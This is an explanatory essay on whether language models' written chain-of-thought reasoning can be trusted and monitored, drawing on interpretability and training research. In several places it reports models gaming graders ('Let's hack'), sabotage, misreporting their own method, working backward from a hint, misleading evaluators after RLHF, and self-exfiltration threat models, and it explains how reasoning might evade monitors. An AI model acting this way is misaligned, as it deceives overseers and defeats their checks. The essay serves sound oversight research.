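# Hard-to-read chain-of-thought reasoning in language models, and what it means for oversight

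## Written reasoning and three ways it can fail a reader

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a hard question, a current model usually writes out some working before it answers, from a few lines to many pages. It might restate the problem, try an approach, check a result, then drop that approach and try another. This working is called the model's chain of thought (CoT). Developers value it because it helps models solve harder problems and because people can read it. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a coding model fixed a bug or merely disabled the failing test can check the chain of thought. People disagree about how much the engineer should trust that text, partly because they use the same few words for separate properties.

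### Why writing things down helps

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. One run through the stack, from input to next token, is called a forward pass.

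Designers fix the number of layers when they build a model. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps a single pass can carry out in sequence. Suppose five cups on a table are shuffled many times, and each shuffle rearranges all five. A person follows the cups one shuffle at a time. A network can do it in fewer steps by combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on, but a long enough series still takes more layers than the network has.

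*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this intuition. Without intermediate text, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those solvable by a logic circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input grows. The cup problem lies outside that class. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. The paper also reports experiments on four tasks, including composing shuffles and repeated squaring. On the tasks that seem to need steps in sequence, models without a chain of thought needed very many layers or failed, while shallow models with one succeeded.

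A little writing does not buy much. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds hardly any power, and one that grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal. (All of these theorems concern what some setting of the network's weights could compute. Whether training finds that setting is another matter.)

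Within a pass, information moves only upward through the layers. A result that takes thirty layers to compute is available only near the top, where few layers remain to build on it. If the model writes the result down as a token, that token enters at the bottom on the next pass, and every layer can use it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for the company's Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the written working, each step after the first divides by the remainder from the step before: 1071 is two 462s with 147 left over, 462 is three 147s with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven 21s, so the answer is 21.

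### Two kinds of training, and what users get to see

After a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection, developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that nearly all the pressure on the model then comes from text that people wrote or evaluated. A chain of thought from such a model tends to be pleasant to read, but training also pushes it to look helpful and harmless, as it does everything else the model writes, which is a reason to trust it less.

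Outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome-based RL) rewards only the result, such as whether the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests. It makes whatever text came before a success more likely, without grading that text. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this kind of training to activations, the numbers inside the network, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to the answer. This can help an overseer, because the chain may contain things that training would punish in a final answer, such as a plan to cheat. But it can also make the chain harder to read, because nothing in the reward favours clear English. Models that have gone through extensive training of this sort are called reasoning models.

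Most people outside the laboratories never see the raw text of a model's reasoning. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns it. Customers receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest Claude models, an empty field. Anthropic originally showed the raw thought process when it introduced extended thinking, and listed trust among the benefits. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising may remove hedges, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A clear summary is therefore weak evidence that Claude's raw reasoning was clear.

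### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A chain of thought is legible if a competent reader, human or AI, can understand it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade legibility from 0 to 4. A 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the question, and a 4 means the person who asked the question can follow all of it. The grade doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so confused or mistaken reasoning can score 4, and so can reasoning that has no bearing on the final answer. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same answer. A completely illegible chain can still get full marks for coverage if an expert who decoded the text would find all the steps.

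A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Readers can't tell whether it does from the text alone. Li, Ma and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful step. The network's activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Emmons and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Experimenters use indirect tests instead.

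A model is monitorable if an observer can use the available evidence to tell whether it is doing something of interest, such as cheating. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, counts actions and outputs as evidence along with the chain of thought. OpenAI describes monitorability as a two-sided property that depends on both the monitor and the model. A better monitor can therefore raise monitorability without any change to the model.

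### One question, four chains

A coat costs 80 pounds. The shop raises the price by 25 per cent, then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. What does the coat cost now: (A) 76, (B) 80, (C) 84 or (D) 100? The answer is B, because 80 rises to 100 and a fifth off 100 is 80.

Now suppose an experimenter adds a line to the prompt: a professor of mathematics believes the answer is C. Without that line the model picks B almost every time, and with it the model picks C almost every time. The comparison establishes that the hint moves the answer, whatever the model writes on the way. Here are four invented chains, all of which end in C. One is both legible and faithful:

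> Raising 80 by 25 per cent gives 100, and cutting 100 by 20 per cent gives 80, so the answer is B. But the professor believes it is C, and a professor probably knows something I have missed, so I'll answer C.

Another is just as legible, and unfaithful:

> Up 25 per cent and down 20 per cent is a net rise of 5 per cent. 80 times 1.05 is 84. C.

This case is difficult for an overseer because the reasoning reads like a common, honest mistake and the hint appears nowhere in it. A teacher marking it would explain percentages to the model and miss that the hint caused the error.

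An illegible chain can still be useful to the model:

> Quarter tall hundred, shed fifth, home. Lantern far. Home slack, lantern, lantern. C.

Suppose that during training "home" came to mean the starting price and "lantern" a note from someone in authority. Then the text stores the intermediate result of 100, the correct answer, and the decision to override it, and later forward passes use all three. Such a chain might be perfectly faithful. An experimenter could scramble the words, see the answer change, and conclude that the words matter without knowing what they mean.

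Lastly, a chain can be incomplete and yet good enough for a monitor:

> The professor's note points to 84. C.

The chain omits the arithmetic. If the network computed 80 internally and then discarded it, the chain omits that too, so it is an incomplete report of the computation. A monitor that only has to flag answers that rely on the hint will still get this one right, but one that has to determine whether the model found the correct answer and suppressed it will fail. A claim that a model "is monitorable" is therefore informative only if it specifies the behaviour to look for.

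*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts the failures of CoT monitoring by where the information gets lost. The chain may omit it, as with the net rise of 5 per cent. The chain may contain it in a form that nobody can understand, as with the lantern. Or the chain may state it plainly and the monitor may still judge wrongly. Omission is the most serious failure because even a better reader cannot recover information that is missing from the text.

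Li, Ma and colleagues found a case where a monitor misjudged readable reasoning. They gave a small open model pieces of code and asked whether each had a security flaw. For one piece of code, the model argued that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory. The argument is easy to follow but wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis, although it had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers rejected it. Across all the held-out cases, the jury's labels matched the human ones 42 per cent of the time, while labelling every case "correct" would have matched them 53 per cent of the time.

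The same study found some evidence that the model's written reasoning was connected to its computation. Suppressing a pattern of activations associated with spotting a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This evidence is weak, at the edge of statistical significance, but it suggests that the written reasoning was faithful in a setting where monitoring failed.

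Their other experiment, which resembles the coat question, used factual questions and a hint from an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases. But seven different analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, so the faithfulness of the chains remained unverified. A rule based on the final answer alone also did as well as the monitor, so it is unclear whether the reasoning text helped.

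### Why expect the text to show anything?

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, offer two reasons to expect that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehavior despite these problems.

They call the first one necessity. The gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, which requires working memory. As the cups illustrate, a long enough sequence of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through the written text at some point. Models also tend to use words in their ordinary senses, because they first learn language from human writing. So on sufficiently hard tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the chain, and by default people can understand it.

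Some links in this argument are stronger than others. The link about layers follows from the architecture, but a different architecture can weaken it, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly before each token. The link about ordinary senses is an observation about models so far, and the lantern chain shows what its failure would look like. Korbak and colleagues also concede that only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so a model could write out the innocuous parts while the incriminating parts stay in its activations. Some dangerous acts also need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work.

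Their other reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their grading, and "Let's sabotage" before committing sabotage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) adds that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. But further training could remove this habit. A penalty on length might be enough, or a model might come to recognise that someone is monitoring its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to reason in writing and how much comes from habit. They warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

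The coat question belongs on the propensity side. A capable model can work out two percentages without writing anything down, and deferring to a professor takes no working. An unfaithful chain there shows that the model can leave a cause unmentioned when it didn't need to write anything. It is much weaker evidence about a task that the model could not finish without writing. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues score only hard problems, and only those the model solved, so that the necessary reasoning must have happened somewhere.

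Both arguments appear to be weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two quantities that roughly correspond to them. No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can solve without written reasoning. As it rises, fewer tasks make writing necessary. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. A more controllable model could more easily stop reasoning candidly. The researchers found that better pretraining and some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can raise controllability. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)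 reports a similar trend from tests of models before release. Which of the three properties (legibility, faithfulness and monitorability) still hold may therefore depend on the model and the task.

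## Association and step-by-step computation inside the network

A capable model can answer the coat question without writing out any steps, so the network must get from the prices to the answer internally. Many people suspect that models nearly always do this by association. On this view, the question resembles many in the training text, the model gives the answer that usually went with them, and any steps it writes play no part in producing that answer. If that were right, there would be very little reasoning for a chain of thought to show.

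We need to define this suspicion before we can test it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as chains of functions. The chain starts from an entity *e*₀, Dallas. The relation *r*₀, "lies in the state of", gives *e*₁ = *r*₀(*e*₀), which is Texas. The relation *r*₁, "has as its capital", then gives *e*₂ = *r*₁(*e*₁), which is Austin. The question has two hops, and Texas is the bridge entity. A network could compute *r*₀ and then *r*₁, or it could have learned the combined relation as a single link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

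If the computation is associative, the model uses only that single link, so its accuracy should depend on how often the two ends of the question occur together in training text. It should do well on Dallas and Austin and badly on pairs that people don't write about together. Replacing a representation of Texas inside the network also shouldn't change the answer. Finding such a representation isn't enough to rule out association, because it might be a by-product that nothing later uses. Each single hop may well be an association even in step-by-step computation, just as people recall from memory that Austin is the capital of Texas. The dispute is over whether models combine such memories.

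The distinction comes from psychology. Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that people have two systems of reasoning, one that works by similarity and by what has tended to occur together, and another that applies rules to symbols. This distinction is often confused with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 finding that people misstate the causes of their own choices. In their study, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. That finding concerns whether people can report how they reached a conclusion, rather than which kind of reasoning they used. Both people and models can misreport careful reasoning as easily as a hunch.

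### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others. The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested it by turning groups of features up or down in the original model.

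In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Together these activate features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", which a direct link from Dallas to Austin can't produce.

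But the same graph also has connections that run directly from Dallas to Austin. So the model used both an association and a two-step computation in the same forward pass, and both favoured the same answer.

One example shows only that such a circuit exists. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) comes closer to showing how often models work this way. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce the word now or later. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle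 layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, replacing the unspoken middle step with another of the same kind made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" may already contain some "8", because the two occur together so often. Swapping it would then also insert part of the new answer. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If this explanation were right, both swaps should work at the same depth in the network. But the swap of the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, so the network was using "spider" before it had computed "8".

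Longer chains leave similar traces. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top at successively later layers. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found evidence of a bridge in Google's Gemma-2-27B. Its prompts pair places with the capitals of their countries, as in "Lausanne, Bern", without naming the countries. The model appears to infer the country first, and a surprisingly small number of attention heads (the units that make up an attention step) carry out this inference.

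Between 30 and 46 per cent of the swaps failed, and these are harder to interpret. The model may answer some of those questions by association. But the lens covers only single-token concepts, and may represent some of those badly, so a failed swap is weak evidence of association.

### Where association does the work

The best evidence for the associative view comes from facts that models learn late, in fine-tuning. Models often fail on combinations of facts that they have not seen combined. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added a training task that maps each bridge entity to itself (for example, Texas to Texas). With this task, even a one-layer network that attends equally to every position could answer unseen two-hop questions. Their mathematical analysis shows that the task pushes training towards a direct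 association between subject and answer. In mainstream models that they fine-tuned, correct two-hop answers consistently coincided with an association of this kind.

This result complicates the prediction about co-occurrence. A right answer to a pairing that never appeared in training doesn't prove that the model took two steps, because training on the separate facts can build the shortcut. It also doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut, since Claude had a direct link from Dallas to Austin and its answer still changed to match the swapped state.

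The alignment researcher Owain Evans had described both possibilities in a talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023). A model might retrieve facts one after another when asked the question, or it might have combined them during training, so that it needs to retrieve only one. The models of the time were bad at both. Evans's group taught models that an invented company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked for Latent AI's response to an ordinary question. The training failed completely until they paraphrased the facts about 300 times, and even then the models did much worse when they had to combine two facts than when they needed only one.

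Models also learned facts in only one direction. After training on a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, models asked who directed it gave her name no more probability than a random one. This held at every size from 330 million to 175 billion parameters. A rule-based reasoner can infer "B is A" from "A is B", but these models behaved as if they had learned only a one-way association.

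*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Both failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Neither memory nor a ready-made shortcut can explain the successes, since the invented fact was new. The failures may occur because information moves only upward through the layers during a pass. The network can therefore use the second fact only if it is available above the point where the first hop finishes, and brief fine-tuning may not reliably put it there. Circuit studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) point the same way, since they find that the network often retrieves the right bridge entity but the higher layers then fail to use it.

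### Questions that nobody has memorised

Models do better at latent reasoning with facts from pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions by combining well-known but unrelated facts. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won the 1937 prize. Few texts are likely to mention both facts. Greenblatt also wrote the templates so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5 per cent, and avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

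Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent. Both had 300 numbers of meaningless counting placed after the question, which helped; without it, Gemini answered 46 and 18 per cent. Every model was at or near chance on the four-hop questions. Gemini has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it with a workaround and reports a small chance that some hidden reasoning slipped through, which isn't a concern for the Claude results.

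These results count against the prediction that accuracy follows co-occurrence, because the two ends of these questions almost never occur together. Familiarity with the individual facts still matters, at least for Opus 4, whose accuracy rose from 31 to 52 per cent on facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, while Gemini's fell to 53 per cent. Another test suggests that recall is a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained a lookup table for every hop, and repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three hops and got more than 75 per cent on four. Matching strings in a table is easier than remembering a laureate, but the model still has to link the lookups in sequence.

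### How much of the work is step by step?

None of this settles whether "mainly" is right. *Verbalizable Representations* comes closest to measuring it. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions from a band of layers at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero, while performance barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgements and finding an answer in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written working held information that the network would otherwise have had to hold internally.

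The same removal disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text far less than its two-hop answers. Anthropic concludes in its summary that these representations play no part in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. So the model produces most of its words without the kind of intermediate step that the lens can find.

Not all of that work is associative. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines at roughly the right column. No numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The network must have been tracking the length in both cases, which is a calculation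 even if it happens automatically.

So "mainly associative" poorly describes how these models handle questions with several dependent steps, which are the questions overseers have most reason to care about. It better describes how the models recall single facts, or how they try to combine facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning.

### Addition, and the model's account of it

Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other path computes only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

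The last-digit path looks like a memorised table, so it involves association. But it also produces an intermediate result that later features use, even in text that isn't explicitly arithmetic. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" is active when the model reads a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and has to predict the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

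Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but the graph for the answer showed no such procedure. In the researchers' account, the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and training on correct answers separately builds the circuits that add, so the explanation need not match the computation.

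Claude answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation played no part in the answer. This makes the case a slightly odd example to use against chains of thought, though people often cite it that way. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later passes could have read and used those tokens. The case does show that a fluent description of a method is poor evidence that the network used it.

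### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at the reasoning Claude wrote before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64 and using it, so the written reasoning was faithful. When a problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, so it seems to have guessed.

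In a third version, the user mentioned in the prompt that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The features for the hinted 4 and for the coming multiplication together activated "4 / 5 → 0.8", and the model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The model had worked backward from the user's answer to get the cosine, though its written reasoning showed the answer being calculated from the cosine.

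When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the hinted answer, the written working changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model still computed 8 and gave the right answer after the hint changed, with some second-guessing along the way. Experiments that examine only outputs can also show that a hint changes an answer, but here the researchers could see the division through which the hint affected it.

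A model can write an unfaithful chain of thought and still have real reasoning to report. In this example, the model did valid arithmetic, but the text presented it in reverse. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

### Can a sequence of words describe a parallel computation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are incomplete because of how transformers compute. A transformer works on a problem in many components at once. Given 24 ÷ 3, it might recall the fact, recognise 24 from the 8 times table and compute the division, all in the same pass. A chain of thought is a single sequence of text, so it can present at most one of these pathways and omits the others even when they affect the answer. They conclude that chains of thought are typically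 partial rationalisations after the fact.

They add that the pathways are often redundant. In their example, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12. They conclude that the model wasn't relying on the step, but that seems too strong. If the pathways are redundant, as they say, the model could have been using the step and still reached the answer another way once it was deleted. The deletion shows only that the model didn't need the written step.

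Networks do work in parallel, as the addition circuit illustrates well, but it doesn't follow that text can carry only one pathway. "The sum is near 92; separately, it ends in 5; so it is 95" describes two parallel paths in one sentence, and the order of the words need not match the order of the computation. Text can't describe all of a model's computation, because even a small model does far too much. The more practical obstacle is that ordinary training doesn't particularly encourage a model to describe the paths it used. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the mechanistic evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, although they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

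Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may be incomplete, and may not match the internal computation piece by piece, yet still give enough insight for a particular task. They also discuss the view that on hard problems the written steps are part of the computation, and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. They object to treating a chain as an explanation without checking it, which about a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers in their survey did. Their example of the danger is a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies it as a static sign and reports "no obstacles ahead". Even if the rest of the report were accurate, this error would send engineers looking for the wrong fault.

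### Does preference training change the computation?

There is some evidence that training after pretraining, taken as a whole, changes a model's internal reasoning, though RLHF could in principle change only how the model talks. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular harms are mostly active on ordinary pretraining text. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model decides whether to answer by connecting these features to a more general "harmful request" feature, which leads to refusals.

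*Verbalizable Representations* compares a finished Claude model with the base model it came from. In one prompt, the user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the finished model is still processing that sentence, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model, it shows only "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point. In such comparisons the two models wrote similar replies, so they differed more internally than in their text.

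These comparisons cover everything that happened after pretraining, including RLHF. A single experiment in the same paper isolates RLHF's effect, using a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens as the model began to answer harmless coding requests. The count was close to zero in a normal model, high after training on documents about cheating, and higher after reinforcement learning on code. RLHF safety training then partly reduced it. So in this model, RLHF changed what the network represented before it had written more than a word.

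That is weak evidence about preference training in general, and it concerns which concepts are active, not how the network gets from one to the next. None of these experiments repeats the Texas or spider swaps on the same model before and after RLHF, so they leave open whether preference training makes a model's reasoning more associative, less so, or neither.

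## How training shapes the reasoning text

Training affects the words more directly than it affects the computation. Over many thousands of updates, the text moves towards whatever tended to accompany a reward. In outcome-based RL, the reward depends only on the answer, so its effect on the text before the answer is not obvious.

### One reward for every token

Write *x* for the question, *z* for the reasoning, *y* for the final answer and π for the model, which gives each possible output a probability. Outcome-based RL adjusts π to maximise

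> *J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over questions and sampled outputs. In the simplest case, *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the second term, π₀ is a reference model, typically the model before this training began. KL is a standard measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

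There is no *z* in *R*. But training can raise the average reward only by changing how likely the model is to write each whole output, reasoning included. The reward for a given output doesn't depend on the network's weights, so differentiating the first term leaves the reward times the gradient of the output's probability. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of an output's probability is a sum over its tokens. This gives

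> ∇E[*R*] = E[(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *b*) × Σ ∇log π(token | everything before it)]

where the sum runs over every token of *z* and of *y*. The baseline *b* is usually the average reward on that question. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing the result on average.

The term in brackets is a single number for the whole output. If the answer beats the baseline, the update raises the probability of every token in the reasoning. It applies the same multiplier to a step that solved the problem and a step that meant nothing. *R* also doesn't depend on whether anyone can read *z*.

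The drift penalty favours ordinary language, because the reference model mostly writes it, but the penalty can be weak. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 when training R1-Zero. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps in a 10,400-step run, so for most of the run the penalty measured distance from a model that had already drifted.

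### Credit for a useless word

Suppose a model answers the coat question eight times and gets it right four times. The baseline is 0.5, so each right output has a multiplier of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The word "anyway" appears in three of the right outputs and one of the wrong ones, and does nothing in any of them. Its summed push is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, so the model becomes more likely to write "anyway". (DeepSeek's algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would double the push here.)

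That happened by chance. If the four uses of "anyway" fall at random among the eight outputs, the push is positive in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, negative in 17, and zero in the other 36. Over many questions, training should not change the frequency of a word unrelated to success on average, though the frequency may drift in any particular run.

Training can also reinforce a word that accompanies success without causing it. For example, a model might tend to write "anyway" just before it rechecks its arithmetic. If rechecking helps, training keeps reinforcing the word along with the recheck. An output without the word would earn the same reward, so the reward creates no pressure to remove it.

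### When the score covers the reasoning

In RLHF, the learned model of human preferences often scores everything the user sees, including any reasoning. The reward is then *R*(*x*, *z*, *y*), so reasoning that looks good can raise it. An early sign of this was the length of responses. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that learned rewards correlated strongly with response length, and that training on them consistently made responses longer.

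*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it much more accurate. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. When the model was wrong, they accepted its answer 65 to 70 per cent of the time, up from 41 to 47 per cent. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the story or invent it. On programming problems, where the reward depended on two simple tests, it learned to write less readable code that passed the kind of tests evaluators would write.

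Later work has cast doubt on this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward model never received the story, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. The model being trained received a version of the story cut so heavily that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed both problems and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

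Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The missing text also can't fully explain the reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, yet the reward hacking did not return. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their work undermines the evidence that ordinary RLHF produces an effect as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

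### When nobody scores it

R1-Zero is the best-known example of training that puts few constraints on the reasoning text. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. It rewarded the model only for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags, because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

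Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The chains grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the several languages in the base model's training data. The reward did not discourage it, since a correct answer scored the same whether the chain was mixed or in English.

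DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when training R1, the successor it released for general use. The reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing gradually got worse during training without the reward. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. One test on a small model can't show whether the mixing had been useful or whether any extra demand on the text would have lowered coding scores as much.

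The fix is also narrow. The lantern chain consists entirely of English words, so it would get a full score, and the odd vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 is largely English too. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1 still often wrote illegible reasoning before a coherent answer.

R1 was not trained entirely this way either. In its last stage of training, a preference model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. A second one, for harmlessness, scored the reasoning too, and penalising bad reasoning directly has side effects of its own. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer led to reward hacking.

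### The price of solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, at first rewarding only correct answers. The solutions got longer, as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than ones from before training. The decline was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

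Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, to make it harder to fool. The verifier stood in for a person checking the work of a more capable system, and in the main experiments it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

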